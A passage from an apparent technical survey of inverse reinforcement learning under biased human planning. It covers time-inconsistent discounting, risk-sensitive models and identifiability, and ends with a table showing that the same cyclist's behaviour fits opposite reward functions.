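The ordinary Bellman equation summarises everything that can happen after a state in a single number. This works under exponential discounting because someone about to enter the state and someone already in it rank the later options identically, and their valuations differ only by the factor γ. With weights 1/(1+t), exercising is worth +2 to a person deciding whether to join the gym but −1 to the same person once inside. Because these values have opposite signs, no discount factor can convert one into the other.

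So the planner needs a separate value for each delay. A sophisticated planner must also compute the value of a later policy that is poor by present standards. It can't do this by taking the maximum or the log-sum over actions, because that would assume that the later choices suit the present self.

Backward induction still works if the task must end within a fixed number of steps. For a soft sophisticated planner, an analyst can start with the final choices and work back, computing for each state:

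Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V₁(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Vₙ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) { d(n) [r(s,a) − log π(a|s)] + E[Vₙ₊₁(s′)] }

The top two lines predict the choice. The last line gives that state's value to an earlier self, for every possible delay n. The term −log π(a|s) is the expected hidden payoff of the chosen action, as in the standard model. If d(n) = γⁿ, the values for different delays are multiples of one another and the three lines reduce to the soft Bellman equation.

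Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs much less bookkeeping, because all the weights after the first step fall by the same factor δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov use one set of values for making choices and another, v, for the long run. With hidden payoffs that average zero, their model is:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βδ E[v(s′)]

v(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) + (1−β) δ Σₐ π(a|s) E[v(s′)|s,a]

The extra term in v corrects for the future self's excessive discounting. It disappears when β = 1.

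The soft version can make very different predictions from the Boltzmann-rational one. In the gym example, the soft sophisticated person knows that they will exercise 27% of the time after joining. When they decide whether to join, that possibility is worth 0.54 points and the expected hidden payoffs add 0.29, which brings the value of joining to −0.17. They join 46% of the time. The Boltzmann-sophisticated person joins only 27% of the time because they are certain they would go home, although they actually exercise on about one visit in four.

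A soft naive planner makes the opposite mistake. They expect later selves to use today's weights, so their plan for state s, seen n steps ahead, has the value

Mₙ(s) = d(n) log Σₐ exp( r(s,a) + E[Mₙ₊₁(s′)] / d(n) )

and the action values are r(s,a) + E[M₁(s′)]. In the gym example this gives 73% again, because the plan to exercise looks so good from a distance that noise hardly affects it.

The soft version also removes a discontinuity. The Boltzmann-sophisticated person joins 27% of the time if the benefit of exercise is just under 32 points, because they expect to go home, and 84% of the time if it is just over 32, because they expect to exercise. Gradient-based methods for fitting rewards will struggle with this jump. The soft version's prediction changes gradually and is 66% at exactly 32 points.

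In a task without a fixed end, backward induction has no final step to start from. The analyst has to look for an equilibrium instead, which is a policy that the present self would follow given that all future selves follow it too. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove that the soft quasi-hyperbolic model always has at least one equilibrium. It may have several, so the model could predict several patterns of behaviour from the same reward. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an equilibrium exists for general discount functions when the person's objective includes an entropy bonus. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies a broader class of problems, in which the value of a later reward can depend on the time and state from which the person looks ahead. These results take the reward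 as given and leave open what can be inferred about it from behaviour.

### What inconsistent choices reveal about the reward

Skalse and Abate answer that question for the Boltzmann-rational variants in episodic environments, where every policy ends the episode within a fixed number of steps. This restriction keeps values finite, because the discount weights 1/(1+t) add up to infinity over an endless task.

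For a naive or sophisticated planner whose discount function the analyst knows, they prove that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when the action values differ by a constant in each state:

Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s)

The analyst must compute both sets of values with the person's own discounting and degree of foresight. Any potential Φ is possible, so behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, as in the standard model. There is no simple formula for the altered reward, but the analyst can always compute it by working backward from the end. The proof doesn't extend to resolute planners, because their values depend on elapsed time and the reward cannot vary with it.

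The same backward construction works for the soft planners in an episodic task, because they also choose by softmax. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove a version of this for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic planners. For any given β and δ, exactly one reward function fits the choices once the analyst fixes the reward of an anchor action in every state.

The remaining ambiguity matters when the analyst wants to know what would be best for the person if their discounting were consistent. Under all three reward functions below, the Boltzmann-naive person joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. The last three columns give the best plan under each reward, first with the person's own discount weights as seen from the start, then with two exponential discount factors.

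| Joining | Exercising | Leaving without exercise | Benefit | Best plan, weights 1/(1+t) | Best plan, γ = 0.9 | Best plan, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 | Join and exercise | Join and exercise | Don't join |
| 14 | −46 | −30 | 30 | Join and exercise | Don't join | Don't join |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 3 | Join, then go home | Join and exercise | Join, then go home |

The person in the middle row loves joining and hates everything that happens afterwards. Compared with the top row, joining is worth 15 points more and both options inside the gym are worth 30 points less. At a weight of ½, the loss counts as 15 points, which the gain exactly offsets. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 27 points, so joining becomes a bad idea.

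Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every episodic environment. It requires only that some action affects the chance of reaching some state before the episode ends, and that the person's weight on the next step, d(1), differs from the γ the analyst wants to use. For any true reward, another reward then produces identical behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with γ.

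The theorem doesn't cover γ = 0.5 in the gym example, because d(1) is also ½. A companion theorem applies whenever the two sets of weights differ at some delay short enough to occur, but it guarantees the ambiguity in at least one environment rather than in nearly all of them. The ambiguity does occur in the gym example, where with γ = 0.5 the best plan is to join in the bottom row but not in the top row.

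The direct cause of the ambiguity is a mismatch between the person's discounting and the discounting used to plan, which can occur even when the person is consistent. For example, observing a consistent person with γ = 0.9 does not determine the best plan for γ = 0.95. The analyst can avoid this by planning with the consistent person's own discount factor, because the unknown potentials then cancel. This is not possible for a hyperbolic discounter, because no exponential discount factor matches their weights at every delay.

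Planning with the person's own weights from the start doesn't fully solve the problem either. The top row describes someone who meant to exercise but gave in. The person in the bottom row never meant to exercise, because it was worth −1.25 + 1 = −0.25 to them from the start. The two behave identically, but an assistant that helped people keep their resolutions would push the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

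These are all possible if the reward is unrestricted. An analyst who knows that going home from the gym is worth 0 can exclude the middle row, and one who also knows that the benefit is worth 30 can exclude the bottom row. The reward for joining must then be −1, if the person is naive and discounts by 1/(1+t).

### Inferring the discount function from a known reward

If the analyst knows the whole reward function, the unknown is the discounting. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, infer it from the moments at which someone changes what they are doing. Time is continuous in their model. If a person stops spending their income and starts investing it, the two actions must be equally valuable at the moment of the switch. The method looks for the discount parameters θ that minimise

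Σᵢ [Q(xᵢ,uᵢ⁻,tᵢ) − Q(xᵢ,uᵢ⁺,tᵢ)]²

where xᵢ is the state at the i-th switch, tᵢ is its time, and uᵢ⁻ and uᵢ⁺ are the actions before and after it. The values Q depend on θ and have to satisfy a continuous-time counterpart of Bellman's equation. Schultheis and colleagues train one neural network to solve that equation and another to calculate how the solution changes with θ.

They derive hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about survival. Suppose the task could end at any moment with a constant risk, but the person doesn't know how large that risk is. If their beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the chance of the task lasting until time t is (1 + t/b)⁻ᵃ. With a = b = 1, this is the discount function 1/(1+t) from the gym example. The longer the task lasts, the lower the person believes the risk to be, and the more willing they become to wait.

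Like the resolute planner, this person discounts rewards by their delay from the start of the task. In one of the two simulated tasks, they first collect a small reward nearby and later leave it for a larger one far away. A naive planner with the same hyperbolic discount curve measures delays from the present moment instead, and tends to do the reverse, setting out for the larger reward but settling for the smaller one when it comes close. So even if the analyst infers the shape of the curve correctly, the predicted behaviour will be very different depending on which starting point they use to measure delays.

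In both simulations, the errors were smallest near the true values of a and b, and the gradients mostly pointed towards those values, even though the researchers had added noise to the switching times. The simulations used the correct reward and the correct kind of planner, and no human data, so they show that the calculation works in favourable conditions.

### Separating present bias from ordinary impatience

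If both the reward and the discounting are unknown, choices alone provide no evidence about present bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov's result on anchored rewards applies to every β and δ, so a model of a consistent person, with β = 1, can always fit the data as well as a model of a biased one.

Economists get around this with exclusion restrictions, like the notice about the gate that changed only the cyclist's future payoffs. Separating β from δ takes two such restrictions and data on at least three periods. Someone choosing in the second of three periods weighs the present against only one later period, so β and δ affect the choice only through their product. A choice in the first period adds information about δ because the person also compares the two later periods with each other.

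In the gym example, suppose members learn that the benefit of exercise is 31 points instead of 30, and that this news doesn't change how they feel about joining or exercising in themselves. The log odds of exercising rise by ½, the weight on the next step. For the naive person, the log odds of joining rise by ⅓, the weight two steps ahead, and the joining rate goes from 73% to 79%. A consistent discounter with γ = 0.5 who likes gym cards would still join 73% of the time. Together, the two weights imply δ = ⅔ and β = ¾.

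The calculation is easy because the analyst knows that the naive person plans to exercise. In general, a naive person's expectations about their future choices never appear in the data, because the person doesn't act on them. A sophisticated person's expectations are correct, so the analyst can infer them from the later choices. The proof in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* relies on this inference and doesn't readily extend to naive people.

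For sophisticated people, each exclusion restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ. Two such equations can have several solutions. For example, with an infinite horizon and 10 states, the theorem allows up to 100 if the equations have no common factor.

Even a unique solution may be hard to estimate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 over three periods. Their method recovered both numbers from exact choice probabilities. Estimates from 100 data sets with sampling error were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so they were fairly precise for the product but not for β and δ separately. An exponential model fitted to the same population gave a discount factor of 0.40, which misattributes the present bias to general impatience.

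The difference can be large. The researchers describe an earlier exponential model of households buying margarine, in which the estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week. If that is correct, a reward four weeks away has a weight of about 3%. But if 0.41 is mostly present bias, with δ near 1, the weight is about 41%. The discount factor was identified from rival brands' prices, which help to predict future prices but shouldn't affect how much people enjoy the brand they buy today. The researchers also estimated the quasi-hyperbolic model on these purchases, but left the results out of the published version because the data are proprietary.

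In an influential study, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) claimed to identify more than this. They analysed women's decisions about having mammograms. Their model added a third parameter for how much present bias people expect to have later, so it could represent partly naive people. In their main theorem, they claimed that enough exclusion restrictions would identify all the parameters for almost all data sets.

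Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that the theorem has no content. Its proof excludes a set of data with zero probability, but that set contains every data set the model can generate. They illustrate the error with a model in which three observations each equal the sum of the same two parameters. This gives three equations in two unknowns, but they determine only the sum. The objection undermines the proof, but the model could still be identified for other reasons, and Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think it may be.

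*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses changes in choice probabilities over the periods of a finite task, and proves that they can determine β, δ and the reward for a sophisticated person. Changes in choices over time are evidence of inconsistent discounting only if we assume some limit on how the rewards themselves change. Even someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year, may still discount consistently if they expect apples to be worth more to them on some days than on others.

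### Bed nets in Odisha

*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) estimates present bias from real purchases in rural Odisha, in eastern India, where malaria is common. A programme offered households insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. People reported that malaria was costly and that the nets worked well, but nearly half of households didn't buy any. The nets also needed regular retreatment with insecticide, so households faced a series of choices with costs now and benefits later.

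The researchers asked people how they expected their circumstances to change. Their exclusion restriction was the assumption that these beliefs affected choices only through the value of the future. They also asked questions designed to reveal time preferences and used the answers as imperfect signals of whether each household was consistent, naive or sophisticated. They assumed that, once a household's type was known, its answers provided no further information about its purchases.

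Under these assumptions, three periods of data determine the share of each type and the discount factors of consistent and sophisticated households. For naive households, the most general version of the model gives only a range of discount factors. Narrowing that range to a single value takes additional assumptions, which Mahajan and colleagues describe as common in such work.

They estimated that about a third of the households were consistent, half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. The preferred estimates of β were 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. Leaving δ aside, a naive household would treat a loss of 100 rupees next period like a loss of 6 rupees today. The researchers calculated that present bias raised the median household's expected costs from malaria by about four times the price of a net.

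These values of β are very low, and they depend on what the model assumes about the reward. When the researchers ignored differences in rewards between the types, the estimated bias became even stronger. Errors in the survey could also make it stronger. If people's answers captured their beliefs poorly, purchases would respond only weakly to the measured beliefs, and that weak response could look like indifference to the future.

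Many economists look for sophisticated people by offering them a way to restrict their future choices. In the gym example, a contract that forced members to exercise would raise the value of joining from −1 to +1 for the sophisticated planner. The naive planner would see no benefit because they already expect to exercise. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest that willingness to give up future options may identify present bias better than exclusion restrictions do.

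The programme in Odisha offered such a contract, which bundled a net with two later insecticide treatments. Mahajan and colleagues found that households they had classified as naive bought it more often than those they had classified as sophisticated.

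## How is sensitivity to risk added, and when can it be seen?

The shortcut through the yard can turn out well or badly, but the standard model values it only by its average result. Someone who dislikes risk would take the shortcut less often than this model predicts, even if they knew the true odds and planned the whole route home.

### Replacing the average with a certainty equivalent

To model sensitivity to risk, the analyst replaces the average future value in the soft Bellman equation with a certainty equivalent. This is the guaranteed amount that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble.

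The most common version assumes exponential utility, in which v points have a utility of −exp(−αv) and α measures risk aversion. A sure amount c is then as good as the gamble over next states when exp(−αc) = E[exp(−αV(s′))]. Solving for c gives the entropic certainty equivalent:

c(s,a) = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αV(s′))]

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ c(s,a)

The softmax over Q and the log-sum that defines V stay as they were, so the likelihood keeps its form.

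For the cyclist, an open gate has a value of 0 and a shut gate −2.69, which average −1.34. With α = 1, the certainty equivalent is −2.06 and the predicted share of evenings in the yard falls from 41% to 26%. A negative α describes someone who likes risk. With α = −1, the certainty equivalent is −0.63 and the share rises to 59%. (Some papers reverse the sign, including *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026).)

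When α is close to zero, a Taylor expansion gives

c ≈ E[V(s′)] − (α/2) Var[V(s′)]

so a slightly risk-averse person subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance. At α = 0 the penalty disappears, which leaves the standard model.

The 59% at α = −1 is also what the older trajectory-entropy model predicted, and this is no coincidence. With α = −1 and no discounting, taking exponentials of the equations gives

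exp Q(s,a) = exp r(s,a) · Σ T(s′|s,a) exp V(s′)

exp V(s) = Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Substituting these into each other until the task ends turns exp V into a sum over all possible trajectories. Each trajectory is weighted by the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its total reward, as in the older model. That model therefore describes a person who is optimistic about luck. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that a single next state with a very high value can dominate this calculation, even if other likely states are terrible. Causal entropy removed this problem in 2010. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) reaches the same result differently, by approximating the distribution over trajectories with the transition probabilities fixed at their true values.

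Exponential utility is popular because adding a sure amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by the same amount. Earlier gains and losses therefore don't affect later choices, and the analyst can still work backward one state at a time. According to *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026), Marthe and colleagues (2023) showed that, among risk measures based on utility, only the entropic family has this kind of recursion.

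The disadvantage is that exponential utility cannot describe moderate caution about both small and large stakes. If someone is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that loses £100 or gains £110, their α must be about 0.0009 per pound. They would then refuse any coin toss that could lose them more than about £763, however large the possible gain. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result, called the calibration theorem.

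### The worst case over a set of beliefs

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, avoid exponential utility for this reason. They assume that people assess costs with a coherent risk measure, a rule that satisfies four conditions. A cost that is never higher than another must not count as riskier. Adding a sure cost must raise the assessed risk by the same amount, and doubling all costs must double it. The assessed risk of two costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, so diversification never adds risk.

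The entropic rule fails the doubling condition. If both outcomes of the cyclist's gamble double, its certainty equivalent at α = 1 goes from −2.06 to −4.68, rather than to −4.12.

A standard theorem says that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions. Singh and colleagues call this set the risk envelope. With P for the envelope, and rewards instead of costs, the action values become

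Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over q in P of Σ q(s′) V(s′)

If P contains only the true probabilities, the result is the standard model. If it contains every distribution, the person prepares for the worst possible outcome. A common choice between these extremes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the total probability. A cyclist who considers only the worst three quarters of evenings counts all the evenings with a shut gate and half of those with an open one, so they act as if the gate were shut two evenings in three and enter the yard 31% of the time.

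An envelope can also represent ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People offered a prize for drawing red usually prefer the urn with known contents. They still prefer it when the prize is for black, although no single belief about the unknown urn could make it the worse bet for both colours. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern with an envelope that contains every possible mixture, so the worst case for either colour is that the unknown urn contains none of it.

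### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their model on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car randomly carried on, accelerated or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The researchers described the four manoeuvres to the participants but not their probabilities.

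After a minute of practice, each person drove for about a minute to provide fitting data and then again for testing. The model driver looked ahead over two random manoeuvres, choosing among 15 control sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as the distance to the leading car and the smoothness of acceleration. The envelope set a lowest and highest probability for each manoeuvre. Singh and colleagues kept the softmax for the observed choice and later choices within the plan. They fitted the reward weights and the envelope together by maximum likelihood. The risk-neutral comparison was the same model with plain averages over the true probabilities.

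The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. For relative speed, the error fell by 11.4% on average but rose slightly for one participant.

The risk-sensitive model's largest gain over the risk-neutral model was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. In this participant's fitted envelope, the probability of the leader slowing down ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. When the cars came close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model gave a higher probability to closing the gap further. But in four segments where the cars were far apart, the risk-sensitive model did markedly worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. The two models were about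 equally accurate for a participant who drove about three car lengths behind and whose envelope showed no clear bias.

It is less clear that the better predictions came from modelling risk. The true probability of the leader slowing down was 0.3, which lies outside the cautious driver's envelope. This driver may have misjudged how often the leader slowed down, and a risk-neutral model with the same mistaken belief might have predicted just as well. The comparison didn't test this, because the risk-neutral model had to use the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants.

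The sideways predictions also raise doubts about how much of the improvement came from risk attitudes. The error in sideways position fell by an average of 11.0%, as much as the error in distance, although Singh and colleagues say that risk came mainly from the leader's speeding up and slowing down, and treat the sideways improvements as less important. The sideways errors were small to begin with, at most 0.42 metres, but this is what one would expect if some of the improvement came from the model's extra flexibility.

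Adding the envelope changed the inferred reward much more for some drivers than for others. For the cautious driver, the weight on the penalty for falling behind was 0.52 with the envelope and 0.56 without it. For another driver, who often braked early, this weight was 0.64 with the envelope and 0.23 without it, while the weight on the penalty for getting too close was 0.07 with the envelope and 0.19 without it. In the model without the envelope, this driver's early braking was partly attributed to a dislike of being close to the other car.

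Another algorithm in the same paper drops the softmax and assumes that people choose optimally for a single step. If the analyst knows the reward, each observed action then rules out some probability distributions, and the rest form an outer estimate of the envelope. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 observed situations. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate eventually predicts every action correctly. It may still differ from the true envelope, because it can include distributions that never affect a choice.

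Many observations rule out no further distributions. Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier driving study, one participant's estimated envelope covered almost every possible distribution. They therefore choose the disturbances that people face. Before each disturbance, their algorithm simulates possible responses to every candidate and favours the one whose responses would constrain the envelope in the least explored directions. They report that this converges faster and more consistently than drawing disturbances at random.

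### Losses that hurt more than gains please

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point y₀, and that losses weigh more heavily. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use its value function:

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains

v(y) = −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

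If k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. With exponents below 1, the modelled person is cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid losses, as people usually are in experiments with one-off choices.

Ratliff and Mazumdar don't apply this function to the rewards themselves. They apply it to the difference between how an action turns out and how much the person thought it was worth. With the reference point at zero, the action values solve

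E[ v( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ) ] = 0

so a loss here means a disappointment. Suppose both exponents are 1 and the cyclist feels disappointments twice as strongly as pleasant surprises. Riding through the yard costs 1 point if the gate is open and 4 if it is shut. The equation becomes ½(−1 − Q) + ½ · 2(−4 − Q) = 0, which gives Q = −3, whereas the risk-neutral value is −2.5. A risk-neutral cyclist who thought the gate was shut two evenings in three would calculate the same −3.

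The observed choice follows a softmax, but the maximum in the equation leaves out future noise. This makes the model a risk-sensitive version of the Boltzmann-rational model. At a temperature of 1, it predicts the yard on 27% of evenings instead of 38%. The model includes another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overweight unlikely events, only for gambles with two outcomes.

The original value function causes numerical problems because it is infinitely steep at the reference point when its exponents are below 1. Ratliff and Mazumdar smooth it there with a small constant. Their algorithm then calculates how the action values change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices more likely.

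The method was tested on simulated agents with known rewards. In a grid where moves went as intended 93% of the time, several value functions were fitted to 10,000 trajectories from a prospect-theory agent. The average gap between the true and fitted policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities) was 0.015 with the correct type of value function and 0.054 with an exponential one. Even the exponential version reproduced the agent's most likely path, so matching that path is weak evidence of which kind of risk attitude produced it.

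In the other test, passengers decided whether to accept a ride at the current price or wait. The prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, but the passengers were simulated. The fitted policies again came close to the true ones. According to the paper's text, more risk-averse passengers are more likely to take the ride, but according to the caption of the relevant figure, they are less likely to. Neither test shows how well the model predicts real people's behaviour.

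### Caution that depends on what one already has

Suppose someone can take €50 for certain or gamble on winning €150 or nothing. They may prefer the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but gamble if they already have €1,000. Exponential utility can't explain this change, because under it the amount someone already has doesn't affect which option they prefer.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to motivate a model in which utility depends on the total reward of an episode. The demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

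E[ U( Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

where U is any increasing, continuous function. A curve that flattens as the total grows describes risk aversion, one that steepens describes risk seeking, and a straight line gives ordinary risk-neutral planning. There is no softmax. The demonstrator never makes a mistake, so a single noisy choice can rule out the true utility function.

To plan with such a function, a person has to keep track of how much reward they have already collected. The analyst can add this running total to the state and then plan in the ordinary way. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so Lazzati and Metelli round rewards to a fixed grid. This only works if the analyst knows the reward. Otherwise, they can't compute the running total, and the state would have to include the entire history.

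The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward. Participants knew all the probabilities and answered for different states, stages and amounts already won. For ten of them, the choice depended on more than the current state and stage. This is some evidence against models that ignore past winnings, including the entropic one. The evidence would be stronger if the questions had been repeated, since people who answer a little randomly may also give different answers for different amounts.

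### Rewards that are themselves random

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) allow the reward for the same action in the same state to vary from one occasion to the next. They try to learn the reward's whole distribution, not just its average.

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's average total is at least as high as that of any other policy. Wu and colleagues replace this with first-order stochastic dominance, which holds if the demonstrator has at least as good a chance of exceeding every possible total. The algorithm measures violations with

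∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the demonstrator's total and the learned policy's total are at most z. One step adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the violations. Another updates the policy, using a softmax over a risk measure of future rewards. The method therefore keeps the softmax, but it doesn't learn the risk attitude. In the main experiments the researchers set it in advance to CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes.

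In a five-by-five grid, a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method correctly identified both goals and the variability at the risky one, but this result depends on what is assumed about the agent's attitude to risk. An analyst who assumed that the agent was risk-neutral could explain the same behaviour by a lower average reward at the risky goal.

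Wu and colleagues also analysed 159 recorded behaviour sequences from mice exploring an arena. The average rewards inferred from behaviour correlated at about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. Models with random rewards tracked dopamine better than a model with fixed rewards. Dopamine is a rare outside check on inferred rewards, but the researchers chose the shape of their best-performing reward distribution because earlier work had found that dopamine signals are skewed.

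In simulated robot tasks with rare, large penalties, the learned policies scored almost as well as the demonstrator. On one running task, they earned 3,469 points, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for direct imitation. The demonstrators had also learned by maximising CVaR, so the method already assumed the right kind of risk attitude. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward, and they leave learning the risk measure to future work.

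### When an attitude to risk leaves a trace

If every action leads to one definite state, the certainty equivalent of the future is the value of that state, whatever α is. Likewise, Lazzati and Metelli prove that in their model, any increasing utility function gives the same optimal policies when nothing depends on chance. Route choices on a road map with fixed travel times therefore contain no information about drivers' attitudes to risk.

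Sensitivity to risk can be seen only when outcomes are random, but randomness is not enough. Someone who prefers a sure €50 to an even chance of €150 may be risk-averse, or may be risk-neutral but find €150 less than twice as good as €50. If there is only one payoff, x, these explanations are equivalent, because the average of U(x) is the ordinary average of a different reward, so even observing choices at many different odds can't separate them. Observing choices that lead to several payoffs in one episode can, because a risk-neutral person values each payoff separately and adds up the values, while U applies to the total. The analyst can also assume that each euro is worth the same before U applies, as Lazzati and Metelli effectively do.

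Risk aversion is just as easy to confuse with pessimism. The entropic certainty equivalent has a form much like the worst case over an envelope:

c(s,a) = min over q of { E_q[V(s′)] + (1/α) KL(q‖T) }, for α > 0

KL, the relative entropy, measures how far a belief q is from the true probabilities T. The risk-averse person acts as if an opponent chose the odds but had to pay for distorting them. For the cyclist with α = 1, the opponent would raise the chance of a shut gate from 50% to 94%. (With α = −1, the distortion is a 94% chance of an open gate, the same false optimism as in the trajectory-entropy model.)

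A false belief can also reproduce the behaviour exactly, without any penalty term. A certainty equivalent lies between the values of the worst and best possible next states, so some belief always makes it an ordinary average. For this cyclist, the belief is that the gate is shut on 77% of evenings. If the analyst finds such a belief for every state and action, all the soft Bellman equations still hold with the same rewards and values. A risk-neutral pessimist with these beliefs therefore has the same policy as the risk-averse person, and an analyst who estimates internal dynamics would conclude that the person is pessimistic.

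So a cyclist who enters the yard on 26% of evenings may be risk-averse, dislike the yard or overestimate how often the gate is shut. The table shows how these explanations differ if the cyclist learns the true odds and the owner then changes them.

| Explanation | Before | Learns gate is shut 1 in 2 | Gate shut 1 in 8 | Gate never shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, α = 1 | 26% | 26% | 50% | 73% |
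| Yard's reward is −1.72, not −1 | 26% | 26% | 49% | 57% |
| Believes gate is shut 77% of the time | 26% | 41% | 66% | 73% |

Accurate information about the odds exposes the false belief, but distinguishing risk aversion from dislike of the yard requires choosing the environment more carefully. When the gate is shut one evening in eight, the two predictions differ by only 1.4 percentage points, and it would take more than 5,000 evenings for that difference to reach twice the standard error. Removing the risk makes the difference obvious, because the risk-averse cyclist then has nothing to fear from the yard.

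Knowing the reward isn't enough to determine the risk attitude either. If U(0) is zero, preferring €50 to an even chance of €150 shows only that U(50) is more than half of U(150). Someone whose U(50) is 55% of U(150) would accept the gamble if the chance of winning rose to 60%, but someone whose U(50) is 90% of U(150) would still refuse. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour perfectly but have no optimal policy in common after a change in the transition probabilities or the rewards. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility function can be much worse under the other.

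Observing choices in more environments narrows the set of possible utility functions, because the true one must fit the choices in all of them. In the €150 example, an analyst could vary the chance of winning to find where the person switches to the gamble. The chance at that point equals U(50)/U(150). If the person never makes mistakes, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so ten questions determine the ratio to within a thousandth.

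Lazzati and Metelli prove that the complete set of optimal policies for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards determines U exactly, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No real data set covers nearly this much, and the theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the reward in each environment. They leave learning the reward and the utility function together to future work.

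## Can the bias be learned instead of specified?

Every variant so far requires the analyst to decide in advance what kind of mistake people make, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. An analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, when in fact the student underestimated the work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to ask whether an algorithm could learn the bias from data.

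The bias then becomes part of an unknown function called a planner, p, which takes an environment w and a reward function r and returns a policy:

π = p(w, r)

The environment w consists of the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. The standard model is one planner, and each biased model in the earlier sections is another. The analyst observes w and the policy π and has to find both the planner p and the reward r.

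### Opposite wishes, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the bias cannot be learned from the observed policy without further assumptions. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the cyclist never makes random errors, always takes the road, and would turn back at a shut gate. Each of the table's five rows pairs a planner with a reward function, and every pair produces exactly this behaviour. The last column shows what an assistant would do if it tried to maximise that reward for the cyclist.

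| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward over the trip | The original penalties for effort | Look for an easier way home |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything | Anything, since every outcome is equally good |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the cyclist does, 0 for anything else | Keep the cyclist doing the same |
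| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the cyclist does, 0 for anything else | Stop the cyclist from doing the same |
| Minimises total reward over the trip | The original penalties turned into bonuses | Make the trip as tiring as possible |

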